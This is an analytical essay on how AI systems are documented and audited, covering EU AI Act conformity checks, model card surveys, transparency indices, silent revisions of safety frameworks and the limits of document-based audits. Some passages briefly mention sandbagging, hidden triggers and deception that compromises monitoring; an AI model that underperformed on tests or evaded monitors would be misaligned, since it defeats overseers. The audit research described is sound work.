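Critics could reasonably suspect that conformity assessment will consist mostly of reading documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), which proposes 66 practical checks based on the Act, supports that suspicion. It labels 53 of them as controls, which concern processes, documents and safeguards, and 13 as tests, which measure how a system behaves.

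The labels do not quite separate reading from testing. Some controls would be hard to check without using the product, such as whether a person can take over from the system at any time. But about half of the tests, as worded, require the assessor to establish whether someone else has done the testing. The check on red teaming, for example, is to examine whether adversarial testing takes place, which an assessor could do by reading the provider's report. The check on model cards covers only whether standardised documentation is available and maintained, so an inaccurate card could pass.

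The number of checks is also a poor guide to effort, since one serious attempt to attack a system could take longer than twenty paperwork checks. The list is a proposal, not a record of what notified bodies do, and the researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden who wrote it say it is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

A technical file is more useful to an assessor if it makes tests easy to repeat. Buscemi and colleagues apply their checks to a system at Scania, the Swedish truck maker, that detects cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. The documentation they describe traces the data from captured network traffic, through processing and the model, to the final alert. It lists data sources, attack types, relevant firmware versions and known weaknesses, such as having few examples of rare timing attacks. It also links the raw captures to the processing scripts, the training data and the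 deployed model version.

With a file like that, an assessor could choose one reported detection rate, find the captures behind it and have the test run again. If the company had written only that it tested the system against representative attacks, the assessor could do little except ask for more information.

Many of the Scania entries are instructions to provide or maintain a record, so they describe what a good file should contain more than they show a finished one. They also do not show what would satisfy a notified body under Annex VII, because vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I.

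The best argument against the suspicion is that notified bodies have substantial powers. They can access the data sets without first proving that the documents are inadequate, and they must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. European accreditation bodies also prefer a product certification standard for Annex VII assessors, reasoning that the work involves more than auditing a management system.

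These powers matter only if notified bodies use them, which takes time and money. A provider that wants a quick certificate has little reason to choose a body known for running its own tests, and the law lets the body decide when such tests are necessary. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unauthorised silicone even though a notified body had approved its quality system.

We cannot yet observe how assessors use the technical file for high-risk AI systems, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. Once assessment bodies start issuing certificates, it would be worth counting how many of their decisions rest on a test the body ran itself. That count will not include hiring tools or most other Annex III systems, because assessment bodies will not make decisions about them.

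## What surveys of published documentation find

Nobody can yet study a collection of technical files written under the AI Act, so the best evidence of how developers document their systems is the documentation they publish. Researchers gather these documents, decide what each one should contain, and count how often that information appears. An auditor can learn from the counts which questions developers tend to leave unanswered in public, but not whether the answers they do give are true.

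### Model cards on Hugging Face

Much of this survey work covers Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used software to search each card for keywords that indicate a particular section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

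| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they trained a model, but far fewer explained how well it worked or where it failed. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all model cards. These results tended to be averages over a whole test set, so a buyer who wanted error rates for people over 50 would rarely have found them.

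Software wrote many of the sections on environmental impact. Of the 639 found, 542 matched the template of a tool that trains a model and fills in part of its card. Automating the entry is a sensible way to get emissions recorded, but it means the 2.0% mostly reflects how many developers used the tool.

*Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, started with the 700,072 models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and narrowed them to 456,545 that were ready to use. Of these, about 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation and 2.2% of risks.

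The 15.9% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15.4%, which is a share of cards. In 2022, 6.6% of all models on the site had an evaluation section. Documentation may have improved a great deal since then, or the two teams may have counted different things. Longitudinal studies can avoid this problem by applying one method throughout. *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026) takes a longitudinal approach to the four subjects in its title.

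Chakraborti and colleagues also examined which developers document risks. Among 7,902 open-source models with enough information to analyse, those with a documented evaluation were much more likely to have documented risks too, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as the model's age and popularity. But among 789 models that had competed on the site's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by test score, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks.

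The researchers suspect that competing for rank discourages developers from spending time on risks. Some high-scoring models may also have been variants whose developers relied on the original model's card to describe the risks. Either way, an auditor shouldn't take a good test score as a sign of careful documentation.

### Traceability in ten cards

Keyword searches can cover thousands of model cards, but they don't show what a section explains. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) reports a close reading of ten cards, which the researchers checked against 43 requirements drawn from AI ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and studies of model cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were popular in early 2025.

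None of the cards explained where, how and when the developer had obtained and processed the training data, or how it logged users' interactions with the model. Puhlfürß and colleagues found only basic version numbers and modification dates for changes to models and data. An auditor could learn from such a card that a model had changed in March, but not what the developer had changed or who had approved it.

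Ten cards are a small sample. The lack of information about logs is unsurprising, because developers who publish models for others to run on their own computers often receive no interaction data to log. The missing history of the training data matters more, because auditors need it to check for copied test questions or unlawfully obtained data. However, the study left out datasheets and other dataset documents, where developers may well have recorded that history.

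### Evidence outside the card

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much a reader misses by reading only the model card. They followed the references in the cards of 26 code-generating models to technical papers, dataset cards and other pages, which gave them 77 documents in all. They then examined what these disclosed about 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, including consent, licences, data workers' pay and energy use.

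A language model scored each document on each aspect by answering five yes-or-no questions. These asked whether the document:

- mentioned the aspect at all;
- said more than that the developer had considered it;
- named a specific object, process or party;
- allowed an outsider to identify it;
- gave something checkable, such as a figure or a link.

The score was the number of yes answers before the first no. A card with only the statement "we care about fair pay" would score 1, and a paper that included an hourly rate could score 5.

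The cards alone averaged 1.77 out of 5. With the linked documents, the average rose to 2.82, and the share of cases with no evidence fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the increase came from publishers' own documents listed in the cards' metadata, so software could have found them.

None of the 26 cards included Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions. But the paper on OLMo 2, an openly documented language model, gives about 52 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for the smaller version. The OLMo papers show that the developer reported emissions for the first two generations and stopped with the third. The cards for these releases don't show the change because none of them covers emissions.

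Across all the model families, disclosure seemed to be getting worse when judged by the cards alone, with 14 large falls in score between releases and 7 large rises. Including the linked documents changed the totals to 7 large falls and 16 large rises. Two of the additional rises were errors, because they came from a paper about a different model.

Some increase in the average was inevitable. Xu and colleagues used the best score among a model's documents, so extra documents could raise a score but never lower it. They also found several cases where the evidence belonged to something else:

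- The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper that gives emissions only for two smaller versions, yet the largest version still received full marks.
- A link from Qwen2.5-Coder led to a page that now describes Qwen3.
- Code Llama's card gives 65.3 tonnes for training nine models, while its paper gives 228.55 tonnes for twelve, so the answer depends on which document the auditor opens.

Correcting for mismatches like these changed the averages by only a few hundredths of a point, which is reassuring for a survey but doesn't help an auditor investigating StarCoder2-15B.

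The language model's scores matched human coding fairly well. Two doctoral students coded 230 of the 1,447 combinations of document and aspect without seeing the model's answers. The model gave exactly the same score in about 76% of cases, after weighting for how the researchers drew the sample. On 80 combinations that both students coded separately, they agreed with each other 79% of the time and the model agreed with them 69% of the time.

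Following links added little information about labour. Even with every linked document included, the documentation for 85% of the models had no evidence on working conditions. The StarCoder paper was one exception on pay, giving an hourly rate of $7.30.

### Scores for leading developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies against 100 indicators. Each indicator defines a piece of information and what counts as disclosing it. One, for example, covers the five main sources of licensed training data. AI agents helped search for information, but the research team reviewed everything the agents found.

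The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without that information, an auditor can't tell whether a model solved the test questions or reproduced answers from its training data.

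The fall from 58 is hard to interpret. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but the team changed them significantly for 2025, adding indicators on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring. Companies are especially secretive about data and usage, so the new indicators probably lowered the average even where companies disclosed as much as before.

The set of companies and the way of collecting information also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new to the index. In 2024 companies had to submit a report to take part. In 2025 some major companies did not submit one, and the team gathered the information on six companies itself. Mistral was one of the six, and its score fell by 37 points, the largest drop.

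But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points although it was not among the six. The averages alone can't show how much of the 17-point fall comes from companies disclosing less and how much from the new method.

The rise in 2024 is more informative for auditors. The indicators had not changed, but companies could now publish new information in the reports they submitted, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was clarification, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create its training data, but companies evidently knew much that they had not published. If information is missing from public documents, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is missing from the confidential files that a notified body or the AI Office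 may see.

A company's score also depends heavily on who designs the scale. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This variety makes keyword searches unreliable. It may help explain why over 90% of the 100 cards covered evaluation measures, while the 2022 search found an evaluation section in only 15.4% of cards, though the samples and definitions also differed.

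Mamirov and colleagues then automated the scoring. For each of 50 models, their software searched for public documents on a list of topics, and three language models labelled each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent by majority vote. This cost less than $3 in total.

xAI scored around 80% on the Atlas, but only 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The Atlas gives 45 of its 100 points to safety tests and severe risks and only 15 to data, while the Index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to data, computing power and other inputs. According to Mamirov and colleagues, xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, so it suits the Atlas.

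Errors in the automated scoring could also explain part of the difference. A majority vote among three language models protects against an error by one model, but not against an error that all three share. The description of the scale is also inconsistent, with 23 topics in the text and 36 in the table. An auditor who hears that a developer is "80% transparent" should ask to see the topics and the label for each one.

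### Complete reports of poor tests

A card from the hiring vendor in the earlier examples could get full marks for completeness even though 280 test applications never received a score. A more careful vendor that noticed the problem and left the error rates blank would get a lower mark.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that combines published test results with information about the tests and the models. The paper warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that an evaluation was good. The score measures only whether the documentation is adequate. The researchers give no grades or pass marks because of this risk, but admit that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

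One system holds records of 101,955 test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The settings most often missing were the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and the maximum output length. For 180 pairs of model and test with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them.

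When reports leave out the test settings, it is hard to explain why their results differ. Three organisations report GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The cause could be different settings, different scoring rules or a mistake. Most results have no second figure for comparison, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and test had a result from only one party.

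These numbers have the same weakness as counts of cards, since a setting that a developer describes in a linked paper may be missing from the database. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the typical test has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. That figure needs even more care, because their database includes a detailed card for just 211 of the 635 tests. Among the tests used on GPT-5, those with such a card score 93% for completeness, and the rest score 11%. The low median therefore probably reflects the database's missing cards more than any failure by the tests' designers.

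### Changes that developers do not announce

A survey usually captures documents as they stand on one day, but developers revise them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions to study how the commitments changed.

Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change.

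Suppose a developer promises outside testing before every release in one version of its framework, and promises it "where practicable" in the next. If the developer writes in a changelog that it has relaxed this commitment, it has announced the change. If it writes only that it has "updated" its approach to outside testing, readers can't tell whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Zhu's strict measure counts a change described this vaguely as silent, while the lenient measure counts only changes that the developer's account does not identify at all.

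Developers clearly announced about 36% of material changes, gave vague notice of 34% and did not mention 30%. The lenient measure counts only the unmentioned changes as silent (30%), while the strict measure also counts those with vague notice (64%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Zhu found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of these changes unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The person who writes a changelog may not know about every edit, so this difference does not show that anyone meant to hide the changes. The coding rules raise the 75% figure, because they count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

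One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Anthropic's own frameworks were among the documents. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments individually and spot-checked the rest. Repeated runs of the model gave mostly consistent results, but no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu's corrections at least went against the study's main claim, since 46 of them reclassified a change from silent to partly announced.

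A simple remedy would be to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five revisions of its main framework. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments, all five visible in the redline. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the developer can justify the revision in general terms without listing what changed.

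Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with different text while keeping the same web address or version label. An auditor who plans to hold a developer to its framework should therefore save a dated copy at the start.

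## When documents are compared with the systems they describe

An auditor can use a saved copy of a framework to prove what a developer promised, but checking whether the developer's claims are true requires comparing them with the system. An auditor who skips this comparison may present a sound conclusion about the paperwork as a conclusion about the system.

### How audits drift towards paperwork

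The best-known account of this risk is *The Audit Society* by the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999), which argues that political demands for accountability pushed organisations to formalise their work and make it auditable. For example, the public wants to know whether a hospital's care is good, but this is hard to observe, so auditors examine the hospital's own procedures for controlling quality. The hospital then puts effort into procedures that leave evidence an auditor can check. Over time, the audits can run more smoothly while revealing less about the care.

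*The Internal Control Explosion*, which takes up Power's theme, describes the change as a move from auditing outcomes to auditing systems of control. It also reports Power's view that there is much confusion in practice about what effective controls are. That confusion makes the drift worse, because auditors can confirm that a control exists even when they can't tell whether it works.

The same thing could happen to the hiring vendor from earlier. In the first year, an auditor runs 2,000 CVs through the tool and finds that it ranks older applicants too low. The vendor responds by requiring staff to test for age bias every quarter and to fill in and sign a form. In the second year, the auditor checks that there are four signed forms, which takes less work than running CVs and gives a clear yes or no. By the third year, the form is part of the industry's audit checklist. Nobody has lied and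 each step was reasonable, but the auditor no longer knows how the tool ranks older applicants.

Procedures are still worth checking, because a quarterly test can catch a problem that appears between audits, and a manager who has to sign a form may look harder at the results. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits, so they go on producing auditable accounts. But he concludes that auditing can add value as well as undermine it.

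BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, has published a method that relies on the client's own tests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) applies it to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of hiring tools. The client analyses its own tool and submits the evidence. The auditors review the evidence and check that it is truthful, for example by reading communication logs or watching the client repeat a calculation.

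Eight of the 14 main criteria cover the statistical analysis, three cover governance and three cover risk assessment. The governance criteria require the client to have someone accountable for the risk of bias, to define that person's duties and to show that the person has carried them out. A client could meet all three and still sell a biased tool. The statistical criteria concern the tool more directly, but repeating a calculation mainly confirms the arithmetic. An auditor who watched the hiring vendor repeat its calculation might never learn that 280 of the test applications had no score.

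Lam and colleagues acknowledge that testing a tool directly may protect better against rubber-stamping. They prefer to verify the client's work partly because some organisations use dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and partly because auditors may lack the distance to judge their own tests. The first reason is stronger, because a second auditor could review the first auditor's tests. That review is impossible if no independent test is run.

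The law can also lead auditors to measure what is easy to count. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that New York's rules require selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but nothing on age. An employer could therefore publish a compliant bias audit that contains no information about applicants over 50. Auditors may not fill gaps in the data by inferring someone's sex or race, so applicants who did not state them drop out of that part of the analysis. The rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

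Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) raised similar concerns about the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have an independent audit every year. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, they warned that traditional audit firms would standardise the work, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could dilute more ambitious technical methods. They wrote before the platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, so they based this prediction on the law and the audit industry. The incentives they describe also apply to AI audits, where a checklist is easier to price and to defend than an open-ended investigation.

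Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors can unintentionally drift toward the parts of a company that are easiest to examine, which are not always the riskiest. A developer's public chatbot may be well documented and well behaved while an internal version has fewer safeguards and access to more tools. A favourable finding about the public chatbot would be true, but misleading if readers thought it applied to the whole company.

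### Model cards and measured performance

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of model cards with the models they describe. It examines sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded such models on Hugging Face and marked each of 39 elements, such as training data or intended use, as fully, partly or not documented. The researchers then ran the models on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

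Documentation was only weakly linked to performance. The correlation between the share of fully documented elements and F1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.23, except on one group of difficult tweets, where it was close to zero. Even at 0.23, differences in documentation account for only about 5% of the variation in the models' performance ranks. Documentation correlated much more strongly with downloads, at 0.62. Good documentation may attract users, or popular developers may document their models more carefully.

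A weak correlation means that an auditor can't rely on a card's completeness instead of testing the model. The cards may still be accurate, because a developer can honestly and thoroughly document a mediocre model.

Kadasi and colleagues also compared the scores in the cards with their own test results. About 60% of the models had no reported score. Of the models they could compare, about 88% scored lower in the tests than in their cards, and the researchers conclude that these developers overstated performance.

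These results are good evidence that the models perform worse on new kinds of text, but much weaker evidence that the developers misreported anything. Most cards did not identify the test data behind their scores, so the researchers used public datasets from similar fields as a proxy. A card that reports a score of 0.85 on hotel reviews may be accurate even if the model scores 0.70 on Amazon reviews. The same problem affects a further test on 1,000 Reddit comments, where the average F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards. The comments were mostly political, and even the human annotators agreed only moderately about their sentiment.

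The missing details count as a finding because nobody can check a score without knowing which test produced it. For 23% of the models, the researchers could not tell which output meant "positive", because the models returned unexplained labels such as "Label0". Safety claims can be just as hard to check. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that developers often warn of harmful content without describing how they tested for it or what failures they saw.

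A well-known case from medicine involved a single model and a much closer comparison. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.)

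*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Those orders are a poor basis for an early warning, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe an old version at one hospital system, but they remain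 a good example of a documented score that did not hold where doctors were using the model.

Outsiders have also rechecked developers' scores for language models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch said OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computing power, a better set-up or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

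Both figures could therefore be correct. An auditor who repeats a test and gets a lower score has to establish that the test and the version were the same before accusing anyone of misreporting. Ghosh and colleagues found that most published results come from only one party, so auditors will often have no second figure to start from.

### What a complete file is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a complete technical file should change an auditor's estimate that a system complies with the law. Suppose 700 of 1,000 providers have a compliant system, so an auditor who knows nothing else about a provider should put the chance of compliance at 70%. Suppose also that 95% of compliant providers and 80% of non-compliant ones can produce a complete file, because a competent consultant can fill in the headings whether or not the system complies.

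If 700 of 1,000 providers comply, and 95% of those providers and 80% of the others have complete files, then 665 complete files come from compliant providers and 240 from the others. An auditor holding a complete file should therefore put the chance of compliance at 665 out of 905, or about 73%. That is only three percentage points higher than the 70% chance without the file, even though the file is hundreds of pages long.

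The auditor could instead test the system, using a test that 95% of compliant systems and 20% of non-compliant systems would pass. Then 665 compliant providers and 60 non-compliant ones would pass, so a pass raises the chance that a provider is compliant to 665 out of 725, or about 92%.

In general, if C means that the system complies and E is the evidence, Bayes' rule gives

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

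The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often compliant providers can produce it than non-compliant ones. The table adds two variations, again using invented numbers and starting from 70%.

| Evidence | Compliant providers that have it | Non-compliant providers that have it | Chance of compliance if present | Chance of compliance if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete file | 95% | 80% | 73% | 37% |
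| File with test results that an outsider can repeat | 95% | 40% | 85% | 16% |
| Passed test that the provider knew in advance | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Passed test that the provider had not seen | 95% | 20% | 92% | 13% |

A missing file is more informative than a complete one. If a provider has no file, the chance that it is compliant falls from 70% to 37%, because few compliant providers lack one. Checking for completeness is therefore a sensible way to decide whom to investigate first, but passing the check is a poor reason to issue a certificate.

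Records are stronger evidence when they are hard to produce without doing the work they describe. A raw output file with 4,000 scores, the exact software version and the code for the test would be much harder to fake than a paragraph on fairness. Tests are weaker evidence when the provider can prepare for them, so a leaked test could be weaker evidence than good records.

The example treats compliance as a single fact, but a vendor can meet some requirements and not others. A test on older applicants' CVs would be almost useless for finding out whether the vendor had obtained its training data lawfully. Systems trained on lawful and unlawful data might pass equally often, in which case the auditor's estimate would stay at 70%.

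### What auditors need to query or inspect

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at minimum be able to query the system. As alternatives, they consider access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its learned parameters. Each can expose obvious flaws, but none is enough to establish how the finished model behaves.

Developers can train many models from the same starting materials. Two models might share their training data and architecture and differ only in the settings used or the random numbers that training started from. They could be equally accurate overall but differ in how they treat older applicants. Even with a flawless record of the data and architecture, an auditor could not tell which of these models the vendor is selling.

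Querying avoids this problem because the auditor examines the product itself. It also lets the auditor try situations that have not come up yet, such as a CV with a 15-year career break, and use the same test on several vendors' tools. The vendors don't have to reveal their code or data. Cen and Alur compare querying to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

The results of an audit are not guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Brundage and colleagues note that changing a filter, the instructions given to the model or the tools it can use may alter a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. An auditor who queries a test installation therefore needs to confirm that customers are getting the same configuration, and a deployment log is one of the more obvious places to check.

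Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a system is not enough either. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their results depend on which ones they think of. A system might have a hidden trigger that no ordinary test would include. A developer that knows the questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

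Auditors with access to a model's parameters can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for failures, which is usually more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little further on new examples. This can bring back harmful abilities, which developers often suppress without removing.

Casper and colleagues also suggest looking for concepts inside the model. Suppose an auditor is worried that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Testing it on a few hundred conversations might turn up no examples, but that would be weak evidence about how it behaves in other conversations. Also finding no trace in the model's internal values of whether the user was conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers. However, the auditor's method might have missed the trace, and Casper and colleagues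 acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

They want auditors to have documents as well, largely because documents help auditors choose better tests. If documents show that the people who rated a model's answers during training were nearly all young graduates, an auditor knows which biases to look for first. The developer's internal test results show what it has already tested. To judge whether a fix worked, an auditor would want the model versions from before and after the fix and the data used to make it.

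### What only records can show

Other researchers begin with the organisation that builds or uses the system. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from commissioning a system, through building and using the model, to any later investigation. They argue that organisations should keep records at each stage so that a reviewer can examine the whole process. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) propose an internal audit along similar lines, in which auditors collect documents throughout development and also test the system.

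The case for using documents is strongest for facts that leave no trace in the system's behaviour. Suppose a vendor of hiring software tried two ranking methods and rejected the one that treated older applicants more evenly, because it was slower. A test of the finished tool could reveal the gap between age groups, but not that the vendor had known about a way to reduce it. Meeting minutes might show that, and who made the decision. Documents might also show a system's purpose when tests can't, since a tool designed to identify staff who might join a union could behave exactly like one designed to predict resignations.

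Investigators can sometimes get a model to reproduce part of its training data, but they can't tell from the output whether the developer had permission to use it. They need licences, contracts or consent forms to determine that.

Cen and Alur accept much of this. They note that one can learn nothing about developers' reasoning from a trained model, even though intent often matters in American law. They also describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders could have noticed growing anger in their feeds, but they would have struggled to work out the fivefold weighting and could not have discovered what the company's staff knew.

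The weakness of these records is that the developer writes them, sometimes after the fact and with an auditor in mind. A vendor that rejected the fairer method could leave its comparison of the methods out of the minutes. Tests have an advantage because what a company says about its motives can't change how the tool ranks a CV.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because they are often answering different questions. An auditor should run a tool to learn how it treats applicants over 50, but has to read documents and interview people to learn why the vendor built it that way and who approved it. The choice is harder when the auditor has the time or access for only one approach, and should then pick the one that better addresses the most important unanswered question.

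Some findings require both the documents and access to the system. Suppose the design document doesn't list age among the tool's inputs. The auditor submits the same CV twice, changing only the graduation year from 2012 to 1988, and the score drops from 81 to 64. The test shows that the tool penalises a sign of age. The document suggests that the vendor thought leaving out dates of birth had dealt with the problem. That points towards an honest mistake and towards what needs fixing.

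### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels for developers of the most advanced models. The levels combine documents and tests in different proportions, and each includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Main evidence | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal information, written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and actual practice; systems the company doesn't mention | $300,000–600,000 |
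| 2. Moderate: several months or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High: several years | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or that involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
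| 4. Very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates that Brundage and colleagues describe as highly uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in demand for audits, although they acknowledge how little the lowest level can establish.

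At level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. As an example, Brundage and colleagues say such an audit might report that three weeks of querying turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The time limit matters because a team with better methods or a few more months might have found such evidence.

At level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. They compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited model and the one customers use, to catch differences like those between the two versions of o3. An audit like this could reveal that a company had reported only its best results, but it would still rely on the sampled tests being typical of the rest.

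Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

These prices are for audits of companies with many models, secret training runs and thousands of possible misuses. Testing a hiring tool for age bias is a much smaller job. An auditor with access to the tool could change the graduation years on 500 CVs and compare the scores within days, so the vendor would struggle to argue that nobody could afford more than a check of its paperwork.

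## How auditors and language models read documentation

An auditor who plans to run 500 CVs through a hiring tool still has to read the vendor's files, if only to find out which version to test. Interviews give some idea of what auditors need from those files. Experiments on related tasks, such as correcting a model card or filling in a checklist, show some of the mistakes that people and language models make with documentation.

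### What auditors say they lack

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditors. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They said that companies often omitted or only partly disclosed where their data came from, how they had sampled it, which model version was involved, which measures they had used and why they had designed the system that way.

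Surveys of published model cards found similar gaps, but these complaints were about access that companies control, so the gaps aren't confined to public documents. Some companies also want to know an auditor's purpose before granting access, which gives them a chance to choose what the auditor sees. One auditor from a civil society group said the people who get access are usually those willing to say nice things about the technology.

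The researchers also catalogued 390 audit tools. Nearly half help to set or manage standards, for example through checklists, statements of principle and documentation templates. Only about a dozen give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data. Auditors therefore have much more advice on what a record should contain than help in obtaining one. Some interviewees also found the advice vague or too narrowly concerned with fairness. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

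The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and by referral, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America. They finished collecting tools in September 2023, before the EU AI Act became law. The interviewees described their own work, but nobody watched them read a file, so the study can't show what they skip or which errors they miss.

### Prompting developers to write better cards

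Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, watched developers, rather than auditors, work on documentation. They gave 16 participants a computational notebook, which mixes code with written notes, and an incomplete model card. The card contradicted the notebook on the software library, the model's settings and the description of the data. The researchers didn't tell participants about these errors, but encouraged them to make the documentation more accurate and complete.

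Eight participants used DocML, an add-on that displays the standard model card headings beside the code. It explains each heading, links to good examples and warns about empty sections. The other eight used an ordinary notebook. Both groups had already learned about model cards. They had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, first completing the card for an existing model, then building a new model and updating the card.

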